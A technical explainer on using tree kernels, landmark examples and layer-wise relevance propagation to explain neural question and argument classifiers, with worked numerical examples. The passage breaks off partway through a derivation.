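# Explaining neural NLP predictions with kernel methods and layer-wise relevance propagation

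## What is being explained, and in what terms

Most systems for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, are now neural networks. Such a network turns a sentence into long lists of numbers, combines them over several layers and outputs a prediction. The prediction may be very accurate, but people can't tell the reason for it by looking at the numbers in between. Researchers have therefore developed methods that trace a single prediction back to whatever contributed to it. One of these methods, from the University of Rome Tor Vergata, gives the network an unusual input, a list of similarities between the new sentence and sentences that are already labelled. The functions that measure those similarities are called kernels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) then divides the network's output score among the labelled sentences.

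Croce, Rossini and Basili (2018), in *Explaining non-linear Classifier Decisions within Kernel-based Deep Architectures*, open with the question "What is the capital of Zimbabwe?" A program has to decide what sort of thing the question asks for, and it decides on a location. Why? One could answer by pointing at words: "capital" counted for a lot, "Zimbabwe" for something, "the" for next to nothing. Or one could answer by pointing at a familiar case, "What is the capital of California?", which also asks for a location. Croce and colleagues are after the familiar case. (They give the California sentence as what they would like a system to produce. It is not an output that they recorded.)

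*Token relevance* is the share of the score that goes to a token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. *Landmark relevance* is the share that goes to a familiar case. The two are easy to confuse, because a person who reads the California sentence immediately notices the word "capital" in it.

### The terms, with small numbers

A classifier is a function that takes an input and picks one class from a fixed list. A neural classifier first gives each class a raw score, its *logit*, which can be any number. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. As an invented example, suppose the Zimbabwe question gets logits of 3 for LOCATION, 1 for ENTITY and 0 for NUMBER. The softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the classifier picks LOCATION.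 The figure to explain is the logit of 3, because the 84% also changes whenever the logit for ENTITY or NUMBER changes, which makes it awkward to explain.

A *kernel* is a similarity function between two objects that equals a dot product in some feature space. A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, a feature space could have one entry for every English word, set to 1 if a question contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The dot product of two questions is then the number of words they share. The Zimbabwe and California questions share five, which is every word except the name of the place. Kernels are attractive because they can compute this number without writing out the two enormous lists. The Tor Vergata work uses tree kernels, which compare two sentences by the fragments that their parse trees (diagrams of grammatical structure)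 share. *Deep Learning in Semantic Kernel Spaces* (Croce, Filice and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of features in such a space in the billions.

A *landmark* is a labelled training example to which the classifier compares every new input. Here are three, with the word-counting kernel divided by six, because every question in the example happens to have six words:

| Landmark | Its label | Kernel value against the Zimbabwe question | Relevance for LOCATION |
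|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of California?" | LOCATION | 5/6 = 0.83 | +3.4 |
| "What is the population of Mozambique?" | NUMBER | 4/6 = 0.67 | −0.3 |
| "What is a fear of slime?" | ENTITY | 3/6 = 0.50 | −0.1 |

No words enter the network. Its entire input is the list 0.83, 0.67, 0.50. (The real system for questions has 500 landmarks, so its list has 500 entries.)

*Relevance*, the last column, is the share of the output score that LRP gives to an input. The three shares add up to 3.0, the logit for LOCATION, a property called conservation. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) interprets a positive share as evidence for the class and a negative share as evidence against it. The Mozambique question therefore counts slightly against LOCATION, even though it is quite similar to the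 Zimbabwe question. Real kernels can also give high similarities to questions of different classes. *Auditing Deep Learning processes through Kernel-based Explanatory Models* (Croce, Rossini and Basili, 2019) reports a value of 0.98 between "What is the capital of Ethiopia?" and "What is the population of Nigeria?", the highest of the five pairs of questions it lists, although one question asks for a location and the other for a number. Similarity alone can't determine the class, because the class depends on what the network does with the whole list of similarities, which is what LRP traces.

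Now suppose a different network takes the six words themselves as input and also computes a score of 3.0 for LOCATION. LRP would divide the score among the words, perhaps 2.0 for "capital", 0.7 for "Zimbabwe", 0.3 for "what", 0.1 for "of", 0 for "is" and −0.1 for "the". LRP follows the same procedure in both networks, distributing the score over whatever inputs the designer chose.

A list of words doesn't explain why "capital" should suggest a location, and a landmark comes without any indication of what it has in common with the new question. Rossini, Croce and Basili (2019), in *On the Readability of Kernel-based Deep Learning Models in Semantic Role Labeling*, argue that analogies suit short texts better, since a short text may contain few nontrivial words worth highlighting. Their example is "What year did Oklahoma become a state?", which the system labels NUMBER by analogy with "The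 film Jaws was made in what year?" An English speaker sees "what year" in both questions and infers that this is the reason. The inference is probably right, but the explanation doesn't confirm it, because LRP assigned a score to the *Jaws* question as a whole, and that score would look the same if the similarity had come from another part of the parse trees.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion test

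Rossini and colleagues also give a worse analogy, in which the Oklahoma question is labelled NUMBER because it resembles "What is the population of Mozambique?" The label is still right, but they find this argument clearly less convincing because a year and a population are different sorts of number. They are judging *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, and a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. If most of the score came from the Mozambique question, then the Mozambique explanation is the faithful one, even though the *Jaws* explanation is more convincing.

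In the 2019 auditing paper, Croce and colleagues ask for something close to both. They require "informativeness", meaning that the process that generates the explanation should depend heavily on how the system processes its input, and they expect users to trust a decision according to the "linguistic plausibility" of the analogy. Rossini and colleagues go further and claim that the design enforces full adherence between the explanation and the decision. This claim has some support, because the similarities are the network's input, so the explanation uses the same quantities as the decision. But the argument rests on how the system is built, and quantities from inside a model can still mislead. In their review of the field, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) give the example of attention weights, the numbers by which many language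 networks set how much each word contributes to the next step. Many people had treated these weights as explanations. An experiment on text classification, question answering and inference then found that the weights did not consistently agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that altering them did not consistently alter the predictions.

A *deletion test* checks whether an explanation is faithful without relying on human judgment. The tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks as most relevant, runs the model again and measures how much its score or accuracy changes. If the LOCATION logit falls from 3.0 to 0.9 without "capital" and stays at 3.0 without "the", the test gives some support to a ranking that puts "capital" first. The tester can also delete a landmark, for instance by setting its similarity to zero.

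One weakness of the test is that deleting words can leave the model with an unnatural sentence. Sun and colleagues reproduce an example that starts from "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" and removes the least important word at each step. "Advertisement" is the most important word for two steps and the least important at the third. A change in the score after a deletion may therefore come partly from the missing evidence and partly from the unnatural wording that remains. Croce and colleagues used human judges in their evaluations, which bears more directly on plausibility.

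### Two tasks

Question classification assigns a question to one of a fixed set of answer types, so that a question-answering system can search for the right kind of answer. The standard UIUC dataset has 5,452 training questions and 500 test questions in six classes, including LOCATION, HUMAN, NUMBER, ENTITY and DESCRIPTION. The classes are broad enough that years and populations share one label, as the Oklahoma example shows.

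The other task is *argument classification*, a step in semantic role labelling, which works out who does what to what in a sentence. A verb evokes a *frame*, a type of situation with named roles. "Bring the fruit onto the dining table" evokes the frame BRINGING, in which "the fruit" is the THEME (the thing that moves) and "onto the dining table" is the GOAL. Argument classification assigns a role to a phrase that has already been identified. Croce and colleagues extracted 1,300 single arguments from HuRIC, a collection of over 650 transcribed commands to a robot, with 18 frames and about 60 roles. Because that is little data for a neural network, they trained and tested ten times on different splits. Rossini and colleagues repeated the work on a smaller Italian set of about 240 commands.

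The robot commands contrast with the questions because highlighting the phrase being classified would not explain its role. In "close the jar", the phrase "the jar" is the CONTAINING OBJECT of a frame called CLOSURE. In "take the jar to the table of the kitchen", it is the THEME of BRINGING. The same two words fill both roles, and the verb and surrounding grammar determine which role applies. An analogy with a whole command includes this context, but the person still has to find the relevant parts.

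### Where the method comes from

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to identify which pixels led an image classifier to its prediction. They defined LRP as a set of constraints on how relevance may pass from layer to layer, so more than one algorithm can qualify. In the same paper, they also decompose the predictions of kernel-based image classifiers down to single pixels.

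Croce and colleagues introduced the kernel-based deep architecture (KDA) separately, in 2017, to improve accuracy and reduce computation. It is a feed-forward network, meaning that information runs only from input to output. Its input is the vector of similarities to the landmarks, which passes through a fixed layer computed in advance with the Nyström method, a technique for approximating large tables of kernel values. The 2018 workshop paper introduced the idea of running LRP backwards through the network. Three papers followed in 2019: the auditing paper, the extension to Italian, and the journal article *Neural embeddings* (Croce, Rossini and Basili, 2019), which presents the link back to landmarks as a property that the architecture has by design.

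The 2021 review by Sun and colleagues classifies the combination of kernel methods and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as "landmark based interpretation". The review mainly divides methods into training-based methods, used to find the training examples responsible for a prediction, and test-based methods, used to find the responsible parts of the new input. Hybrid methods are used to find both. Landmark explanation is training-based, while LRP on words is test-based, so LRP's category depends on the network's input.

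The review also separates *joint* methods, where the means of interpretation is part of the model, from *post-hoc* methods, which are applied after training. It counts landmark explanation as both, with the kernel architecture as the joint part and LRP as the post-hoc part. "Joint" is not quite accurate, because the review describes the kernel part as training together with the rest of the model, whereas in the experiments they reported in 2017, Croce and colleagues computed the kernel layer beforehand and kept it fixed while the other layers trained. The review also presents the California sentence as an explanation the system generated, which is more than the original papers claim.

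The term "training-based" can also be misunderstood. Influence functions, which belong to the same group, estimate how the trained model would change if a given training example had counted for more or less during training. Landmark relevance measures how much similarity to an example contributes to a prediction. With 500 landmarks out of 5,452 training questions, about nine in ten training questions can never receive any relevance, however much the network learned from them.

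The published method stops at the landmarks. Each entry of the input vector belongs to one landmark, so LRP cannot assign relevance to individual words when it reaches the input layer. In 2019 Croce and colleagues described the method as redistributing the prediction value to training entries, and they left analysis by features to further research. To reach the tokens of the Zimbabwe question, one has to divide each kernel similarity among the words that produced it, and there is more than one way to do so. With the word-counting kernel, equal shares for the five words in common would assign "the" 0.68 of the California landmark's 3.4, the same as "capital", and would assign "Zimbabwe" nothing.

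## Building a classifier on similarities to known examples

The designer of a kernel-based deep architecture (KDA) must choose a kernel and a set of known examples, called landmarks, before training. A fixed formula then turns each sentence's similarities to the landmarks into a vector, and an ordinary neural network learns to classify the vectors. The kernel and the landmarks matter most for the explanations, because the kernel determines what "similar" means and an explanation can cite only landmarks as examples.

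### Choosing the kernel

The simplest option is the word-counting kernel from the Zimbabwe example, usually called a bag-of-words kernel. It ignores word order, grammar and meaning. Croce, Moschitti and Basili (2011), in *Structured Lexical Similarity via Convolution Kernels on Dependency Trees*, compare "What is the width of a football field?" with "What is the dimension of an ice hockey goal?" Both questions ask for a measurement, and they share the words "what", "is", "the" and "of". But the football question shares the same four with "What is the capital of Zimbabwe?", so counting shared words doesn't separate the good match from the bad one.

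A tree kernel compares parse trees instead. It adds up a score over every pair of nodes, one from each tree:

TK(T₁, T₂) = Σ Σ Δ(n₁, n₂)

The sums run over all nodes n₁ of the first tree and all nodes n₂ of the second. Δ(n₁, n₂) is the number of common fragments rooted at n₁ and n₂. Longer sentences contain more fragments, so researchers usually divide TK(T₁, T₂) by the square root of TK(T₁, T₁) × TK(T₂, T₂). The result lies between 0 and 1, and every sentence has a similarity of 1 to itself.

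Tree kernels differ in which fragments they count. In the older syntactic tree kernel, a fragment must keep either all of a node's children or none. *Efficient Convolution Kernels for Dependency and Constituent Syntactic Trees* (Moschitti, 2006) introduced the partial tree kernel, whose fragments can keep some children and drop others. For the phrase "brought a cat", Moschitti counts 17 fragments under the older rule and 30 under the new one.

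The looser rule makes a big difference for dependency trees, in which each word attaches to the word it modifies. In "direct stock purchase plan", Moschitti's example, the first three words attach to "plan". The older kernel can match the three modifiers only as a set, while the partial tree kernel can also match "stock purchase plan" or "direct purchase plan". Moschitti found his kernel slightly less accurate than the older one on phrase-structure trees and much more accurate on dependency trees.

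The Tor Vergata group works with dependency trees. Tree kernels can't process labels on the links between words, so in 2011 Croce and colleagues turned each label into a node. In the version the group later used for its KDA, a node such as "subject" has a part-of-speech tag below it and the word itself below the tag.

For example, the trees for "a cat" and "a dog" each have a noun-phrase node on top, a determiner node and a noun node below it, and a word below each of those. The two "a" leaves share one fragment. The determiner nodes share two (the bare node, and the node with "a" under it), the noun nodes share one (the bare node), and the noun-phrase nodes share six. The total is 10, compared with 15 for "a cat" and itself, so the normalised similarity is 10/15, or 0.67.

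This kernel treats "cat" and "dog" as no more alike than "cat" and "theorem". The smoothed partial tree kernel, which Croce and colleagues introduced in 2011, replaces the yes-or-no match between two nodes with a graded similarity σ. For words, σ is the cosine between two word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which each word occurs. If n₁ and n₂ are both leaves, then Δ(n₁, n₂) = μλσ(n₁, n₂). Otherwise:

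Δ(n₁, n₂) = μ σ(n₁, n₂) × [ λ² + Σ λ^(d(I₁) + d(I₂)) × Π Δ(child of n₁, child of n₂) ]

Here I₁ is a selection of children of n₁, in order, and I₂ is an equally long selection of children of n₂, also in order. The sum runs over all such pairs of selections. The product pairs the selected children by position and multiplies the scores of the pairs. Each score comes from the same formula applied one level further down, until the calculation reaches the words. If σ is 1 for identical labels and 0 otherwise, the formula becomes the partial tree kernel, apart from a small difference in the weight of the leaves.

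Suppose σ is 0.8 for "cat" and "dog", and both λ and μ are 1. The total for the two phrases rises from 10 to 14, and their normalised similarity rises from 0.67 to 0.93. Under exact matching, the largest fragment shared by the football and hockey questions is a grammatical structure that includes "what", "the" and "of" but not the nouns. With smoothing, the two questions match almost completely.

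The two decay factors, μ and λ, reduce the weight of large fragments. Every further level of depth multiplies a fragment's score by μ again, so μ penalises tall fragments. The exponent d is the number of child positions from the first selected child to the last, including any skipped in between, so λ penalises long selections and selections with gaps. With λ at 0.4, skipping one child in both trees multiplies the score by 0.16. (Moschitti's formula of 2006 counts the distance as one position shorter, which is worth knowing when comparing values of λ between papers.)

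In the question experiments with the KDA, Croce and colleagues set both decay factors to 0.4. With both factors at 1, single words contribute 2 of the 15 points that "a cat" scores against itself, or 13%. With both at 0.4, they contribute 59%. This is only a toy phrase, but it suggests that strong decay brings a tree kernel much closer to simply matching words. The billions of larger fragments still count, but each adds very little.

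The group's question classifier uses a further extension, the compositionally smoothed partial tree kernel. In "What instrument does Hendrix play?", the word "instrument" is informative mainly because it is the object of "play". The compositional kernel labels the node above "instrument" with both words, "play" as the head and "instrument" as the modifier. It represents the pair by the vector Ah + Bm, where h and m are the word vectors of the head and modifier, and A and B are weight matrices. Two questions can then match on "play an instrument" as a unit, as well as on each word separately.

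These refinements improve accuracy but make explanations harder to read. Croce and colleagues reported in 2011 that their kernels cut question classification errors by 41% compared with the previous best system. However, a landmark can score highly without sharing a noun with the new question. Word vectors also give high similarity both to words that could replace each other and to words that often occur together. A reader will probably look for a meaning shared by the cited landmark and the new question, but sometimes they share only a topic.

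The similarity function must produce a positive semi-definite Gram matrix, which means that the similarities could all have come from dot products between real vectors. The projection described below takes square roots that exist only if this condition holds. Croce and colleagues sketch a proof that the smoothed kernel meets the condition, provided that σ does. They note that multiplying only the λ^(d(I₁) + d(I₂)) term by σ would not give a valid feature space.

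Computing the recursion naively would take exponential time. Moschitti reuses the scores for shorter selections of children to compute those for longer ones, and he skips node pairs with different labels. On natural-language parse trees, the running time then grows roughly linearly with the number of nodes. The smoothed kernels can't skip as many pairs, so they take longer to compute. Even one comparison is slow next to a dot product of two short vectors, so the number of comparisons matters a great deal.

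### Choosing the landmarks

Croce and colleagues draw their landmarks from the training questions uniformly at random, without replacement. They cite *Sampling Methods for the Nyström Method* (Kumar, Mohri and Talwalkar, 2012) as showing that this works about as well as more complex policies.

The evidence is narrower than that, because Kumar and colleagues didn't test text or tree kernels. They used two data sets of face photographs and one each of handwritten digits, proteins and abalones (sea snails). They scored each sampling method by how close its approximation came to the best possible one of rank 100, with a score of 100 for matching it. Uniform sampling beat two schemes that favour examples with large kernel values on all five data sets. Sampling without replacement also beat sampling with replacement.

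The paper also tests adaptive methods, which use the data to choose landmarks, with mixed results. One of them often did worse than uniform sampling, and when the landmarks made up 20% of the data, uniform sampling beat many of them. Only K-means clustering, which sorts the data into groups and uses the centre of each group as a landmark, did better throughout. With landmarks amounting to 10% of the data, about the same proportion as 500 landmarks in the question training set, K-means scored between 10 and 19 points higher than uniform sampling on every data set. It took about 2 to 15 seconds, compared with less than one for uniform sampling, but the extra time is small for a choice made only once.

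K-means would spoil the explanations, however, because the centre of a group is an average of parse trees rather than a sentence anyone could quote. One could use the real question nearest to each centre instead, but this would probably make the approximation somewhat worse.

A better candidate picks real examples from the start. In *Randomly pivoted Cholesky*, Chen, Epperly and colleagues (2022) choose landmarks one at a time. After each choice, they calculate how much of each example's similarity to itself the current landmarks fail to reproduce, then draw the next landmark at random with probability proportional to that shortfall. A question very similar to an existing landmark has almost no shortfall, so the draw favours questions unlike any landmark. This would reduce near-duplicate landmarks, which make relevance harder to interpret.

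Chen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with uniform sampling on 10,000 points arranged as a smiling face, with only 100 in the eyes. Uniform sampling tended to miss the eyes, but their method found them. They also tried always taking the example with the largest shortfall, but on a second data set this greedy rule chose too many outliers as landmarks. In a set of questions, the outliers would probably be the oddest questions, which make poor analogies.

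The adaptive method also needs little extra computation. For *N* examples and *k* landmarks, it computes (*k* + 1)*N* kernel values, compared with *kN* for uniform sampling. With 5,452 training questions and 500 landmarks, that adds 5,452 kernel values to about 2.7 million. *Accelerated decomposition of bistochastic kernel matrices by low rank approximation* (2025) describes such algorithms as an informed way to subsample a data set, since they select the examples and factorise the approximated matrix in the same pass.

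Better landmarks would probably not raise the question classifier's accuracy by much, because accuracy hardly changes once there are about 600 random ones. They could improve the explanations more. If a type of question makes up 1% of the training set, 500 random landmarks will include about five examples of it, which is enough to cite, but 100 random landmarks have more than a one-in-three chance of including none. The network could still classify such questions correctly from their pattern of similarities to the other landmarks, but there would be no example of the right type to use as an analogy in the explanation.

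The random choice of landmarks also affects explanations. Croce and colleagues report accuracies averaged over five samplings of landmarks, which is good practice for measuring accuracy. An explanation can't be averaged this way because it comes from one trained network with one set of landmarks. A second network with the same accuracy could give the same answer, but with an explanation based on entirely different questions.

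### Turning similarities into a vector

Let *n* be the number of training examples and *l* the number of landmarks. The full Gram matrix G has *n* × *n* entries, nearly 30 million for the question data. The Nyström method computes only the columns of G that belong to landmarks. These columns form a matrix C, with *n* rows and *l* columns. Within C there is a small square matrix W, which holds the similarities of the landmarks to each other. The approximation is

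G ≈ C W† Cᵀ

where W† is the pseudo-inverse of W (the ordinary inverse, if W has one) and Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns exchanged.

The formula comes from approximating each example's vector in the feature space by the nearest weighted combination of the landmarks' vectors. Least squares gives the weights as cW†, where c is the row of similarities between the example and each landmark. The dot product of two approximated examples, with rows c and c′, is then c W† c′ᵀ, and computing this for all pairs of examples gives C W† Cᵀ.

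The next step splits this expression into two identical halves. Singular value decomposition writes W as U S Uᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and S is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, the singular values. Therefore W† = U S^(−1/2) S^(−1/2) Uᵀ, and

G ≈ (C U S^(−1/2)) (C U S^(−1/2))ᵀ

Each half is a table with one short row per example, and the dot products of these rows approximate the original kernel. For any sentence, including one outside the training set, the short vector is

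x̃ = c U S^(−1/2)

So a sentence needs only *l* kernel computations and one matrix multiplication to become a vector of *l* numbers.

For example, the Zimbabwe question can be approximated using the bag-of-words kernel and two landmarks, the questions about the capital of California and the population of Mozambique. The landmarks have a similarity of 4/6 to each other. The Zimbabwe question has a similarity of 5/6 to the California landmark and 4/6 to the Mozambique landmark, so c = (0.83, 0.67). W has the singular values 5/3 and 1/3, and the formula gives x̃ = (0.82, 0.20). With the least-squares weights, the approximated question is exactly 0.7 times the California landmark plus 0.2 times the Mozambique landmark.

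This mixture preserves much of the original question, but not all of it. The Zimbabwe question's similarity to itself is 1, but the approximation gives 0.72. The word "Zimbabwe" is missing because neither landmark contains it. "Capital" is present at a strength of 0.7, and so is "California", which isn't in the original question, because both words occur in the same landmark and the method can't include one without the other. More landmarks reduce such losses, but any part of a sentence that the landmarks can't represent has no effect on the network and so can't appear in an explanation.

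Each entry of x̃ also mixes both similarities, the first being proportional to their sum and the second to their difference. With 500 landmarks, every entry can mix all 500 similarities. Explaining a prediction in terms of landmarks therefore requires going back through the projection to c, where each entry is the similarity to one landmark.

Croce and colleagues say a projection takes O(kl + l²) operations, where *k* is the average number of basic operations in one kernel computation. The kl term is for comparing the sentence with *l* landmarks, and the l² term is for the matrix multiplication. With 500 landmarks, the multiplication takes 250,000 small steps, which a computer does almost instantly. For tree kernels, the comparisons take most of the time, and the complexity is effectively O(kl). The comparisons don't depend on one another, so up to *l* processors could share them.

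### Training the network

The rest of the KDA is a standard feed-forward network. The vector c enters at the input layer, the Nyström layer multiplies it by U S^(−1/2), and the result passes through hidden layers of the form

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁ Hₜ + bₜ)

Here Hₜ is a matrix of weights, bₜ is a list of biases, and f is the rectified linear unit, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without f, the layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. A last layer produces one logit per class, and a softmax follows.

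Croce and colleagues used two hidden layers, each as wide as the number of landmarks. With 600 landmarks, the network has more than 720,000 adjustable weights for 5,452 training questions, so it could easily memorise its training data. They took the usual precautions of dropout (switching off random units during training), a penalty on large weights, and early stopping (keeping the version of the network that does best on separate development data). Training minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

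Training changes only the hidden layers and the output layer. In preliminary experiments, the group also tried adjusting the Nyström layer, but this had no significant effect and they left it fixed, noting that the question needed more exploration. Fixing the layer helps interpretation because dot products between the vectors x̃ continue to approximate the kernel, so two sentences that the kernel rates as similar enter the trainable part of the network as similar vectors. The hidden layers can still depart from the kernel's notion of similarity, but a trainable Nyström layer would let the network do so one layer earlier.

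### Accuracy and cost

On the question data, Croce and colleagues compared the KDA with three other classifiers. The first is a linear support vector machine (SVM) trained on the same Nyström vectors, without hidden layers. The second is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the words of a sentence. The third is a full kernel SVM, which keeps a subset of the training examples, called support vectors, and classifies a new question by a weighted sum of its similarities to them. The saving in the table is the share of the full kernel SVM's comparisons that a classifier avoids for each new question.

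| Classifier | Landmarks | Accuracy | Linear SVM on the same vectors | Kernel computations saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | 100 | 88.5% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| KDA | 200 | 92.2% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| KDA | 400 | 93.7% | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| KDA | 600 | 94.3% | 92.8% | 84.5% |
| KDA | 800 | 94.3% | 93.0% | 79.3% |
| KDA | 1,000 | 94.2% | 93.6% | 74.2% |
| Convolutional network | none | 93.6% | | |
| Full kernel SVM | none (3,873 support vectors) | 95.0% | | 0% |

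The test set has only 500 questions, so one percentage point is five questions. The KDA leads the convolutional network by three or four questions and trails the full kernel SVM by three or four, so I wouldn't rank the three models on such small differences.

 The savings are much more solid: with 600 landmarks, the KDA makes 600 comparisons per question where the full kernel SVM makes 3,873.

Examples could also explain the full kernel SVM's predictions, since its score is already a sum over known questions. But that sum has 3,873 terms, one for each support vector (71% of the training set), and there may not be a few that stand out. Using a small set of landmarks limits the number of terms.

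With 100 landmarks, the hidden layers add 4.4 points of accuracy over the linear SVM, or 22 questions. With 1,000 landmarks, they add 0.6 points, or three questions. A linear classifier on x̃ is also linear in c, because the projection is a matrix multiplication. Its score for a class is a constant plus, for each landmark, the similarity times a fixed weight. One can read each landmark's contribution directly off that sum, without layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) or a choice of propagation rule. For question classification, then, someone who cared mostly about explanations could use a linear classifier with more landmarks and lose very little accuracy.

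This doesn't hold for the group's other two tasks. The first was to rank answers that users post in an online forum. The KDA with 800 landmarks reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.680, compared with 0.653 for the linear SVM and 0.644 for the full kernel SVM. The second was to decide whether a stretch of words fills a role in a frame. The KDA with 400 landmarks scored 0.760 and the linear SVM 0.704. The test set had more than 146,000 examples, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

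The full kernel SVM scored 0.702 on the frame task, but it had only 10,000 training examples, while the other two had 100,000. The number of comparisons needed to train a kernel SVM grows almost with the square of the number of examples, and the complete data set has about 1.4 million. The Nyström method lets the KDA use more data, so part of its advantage over the SVM comes from the extra data rather than from better learning.

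These accuracies are from 2017 and are now mainly of historical interest. The convolutional network in the comparison dates from 2014, and the word vectors come from word2vec, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Pretrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, came into wide use later. The table shows that tree kernels were competitive with the neural networks of their time, but not how a KDA would compare with a transformer.

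The Nyström formula does not require parse trees, however. A transformer can turn a sentence into a single vector, and the dot product of two such vectors is a valid kernel by definition. One could build a KDA on this kernel without changing the rest of the design. The landmarks would then save no computation, because a vector of, say, 768 numbers could go straight into the network. Their only purpose would be to provide examples for the explanation.

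The drawback is that similarity would be less transparent. With a tree kernel, one can in principle list the fragments that two questions share and the score of each, even if the list is very long. With a transformer's vectors, the similarity is a sum of 768 products, and the individual numbers generally have no meaning that a person could name. The explanation would still cite a familiar question, but it would be harder to find out why the kernel value was high.

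## Tracing a prediction back to the landmarks

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts after the kernel-based deep architecture (KDA) has classified a sentence. It reuses the values the network computed at each layer and does not change the weights. In the 2019 auditing paper, Croce and colleagues estimated that LRP takes roughly as much computation as one more pass through the network, which is very little compared with hundreds of tree-kernel comparisons.

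### Dividing the score, layer by layer

The user picks a class to explain. LRP sets the relevance of that class's output unit to its score and the relevance of the other output units to zero. It then divides the score among the units of the last hidden layer in proportion to each unit's contribution.

Suppose the network that gives LOCATION a logit of 3.0 has only two units, P and Q, in its last hidden layer, and no biases anywhere. P has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.75 towards LOCATION, so it contributes 3.5 to the logit. Q has an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.5, so it contributes −0.5. These contributions are the relevances of P and Q.

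The layer below also has two units, M and N. P's activation of 2 is the sum of 2.4 from M and −0.4 from N, so M receives 2.4/2 of P's relevance (4.2) and N receives −0.4/2 (−0.7). Q's activation of 1 is the sum of 0.6 from M and 0.4 from N, which gives M −0.3 and N −0.2. M's total is 3.9 and N's is −0.9, and the sum is still 3.0. M receives a negative share from Q, even though M helped to activate Q, because Q counts against LOCATION.

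In general, let xᵢ be the activation of unit *i*, wᵢⱼ its weight towards unit *j* in the layer above, and bⱼ the bias of unit *j*. The contribution of *i* to *j* is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ is the total before the activation function. Croce and colleagues use the ε-rule, which Bach and colleagues defined in 2015:

R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

Here R(i←j) is the part of unit *j*'s relevance that goes to unit *i*, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. A unit's own relevance is the sum of everything it receives from above, Rᵢ = Σⱼ R(i←j). If each unit also passes on exactly what it received, so that Rⱼ = Σᵢ R(i←j), then every layer has the same total:

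score = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (Nyström layer) = Σ R (vector c)

In a KDA, LRP propagates relevance back through the hidden layers to the Nyström coordinates x̃. It then applies the propagation rule once more, with the entries of U S^(−1/2) as the weights, and stops at the similarity vector c, which has one entry per landmark.

Conservation is a weak requirement, as Bach and colleagues show with a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score. In the Zimbabwe example, where the three landmarks had relevances of +3.4, −0.3 and −0.1, this rule would give about +2.7, +0.2 and +0.1. The question about the population of Mozambique would count as evidence for LOCATION. The ε-rule avoids this by keeping the sign of each contribution.

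### Which score, which ε, and what happens to the biases

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of explanation methods to choices that papers leave unstated. The 2018 and 2019 KDA conference papers both give the probability of a class as an example of the function being explained, but neither specifies an important choice, whether the experiments propagated the probability or the logit.

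Starting the ε-rule from the logit rather than the probability prevents a uniform shift in the logits from flipping the landmarks' signs. For LOCATION, with a logit of 3 and a probability of 84%, starting from the probability multiplies every relevance by 0.84/3, or 0.28, and leaves the ranking of the landmarks unchanged. But the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a shift in the output biases could change the logits from 3, 1 and 0 to −1, −3 and −4 without changing the probabilities. The rule would then divide by −1 instead of 3, which would flip every landmark's sign and turn the best evidence for LOCATION into the strongest evidence against it. When the starting relevance is the logit, the −1 in the numerator cancels the −1 in the denominator.

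Another option is to include the softmax and ask how the probability responds to each similarity. That brings in the other classes, but the response shrinks as the network becomes confident. At 84%, the probability rises by about 0.13 for each unit of logit, and at 99.9% by only 0.001. (Bach and colleagues suggest subtracting 0.5 from a probability before explaining it, so that zero stands for maximum uncertainty. That suits a yes-or-no classifier better than one with six classes.)

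Explaining a single logit also has a drawback. A landmark that raises the LOCATION logit by 1 and the ENTITY logit by 2 has positive relevance for LOCATION, even though it makes the model less likely to choose LOCATION over ENTITY. Running LRP for both classes and subtracting one list of relevances from the other explains the difference between the two logits, which decides between the classes.

Croce and colleagues require only that ε be small and positive. Its effect depends on zⱼ. With ε at 0.01, a unit with no bias passes on 99.5% of its relevance if zⱼ is 2, but only half if zⱼ is 0.01. The rest is absorbed by ε, and Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs all the relevance.

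Biases usually matter more than ε. Without ε, the inputs of a unit receive its relevance multiplied by 1 − bⱼ/zⱼ. If the inputs contribute 1.2 and the bias 0.8, they receive only 60% of the relevance. If they contribute 3 and the bias is −1, they receive 150%. In a KDA, this happens only in the hidden and output layers, because the Nyström layer has no bias. The landmark relevances therefore need not add up to the logit. Bach and colleagues allow the missing amount to be returned to the inputs, but in a KDA this could give relevance to a landmark that has no similarity to the new question. It seems better to report the missing amount separately, so the reader can see how much of the score came from no particular landmark.

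### Relevance as similarity times sensitivity

For the KDA, the layer-by-layer procedure reduces to a short formula. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove that the ε-rule is equivalent to "gradient × input" in any network whose only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, a result they also credit to earlier papers. The proof includes the bias in the denominator and neglects ε.

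The argument works downwards. Suppose a hidden unit's relevance is its activation xⱼ times the slope gⱼ, the rate at which the score changes with xⱼ. This is true in the last hidden layer, where the slope is just the weight towards the chosen class. The ε-rule then gives unit *i* below it the amount

xᵢ wᵢⱼ × (xⱼ / zⱼ) × gⱼ

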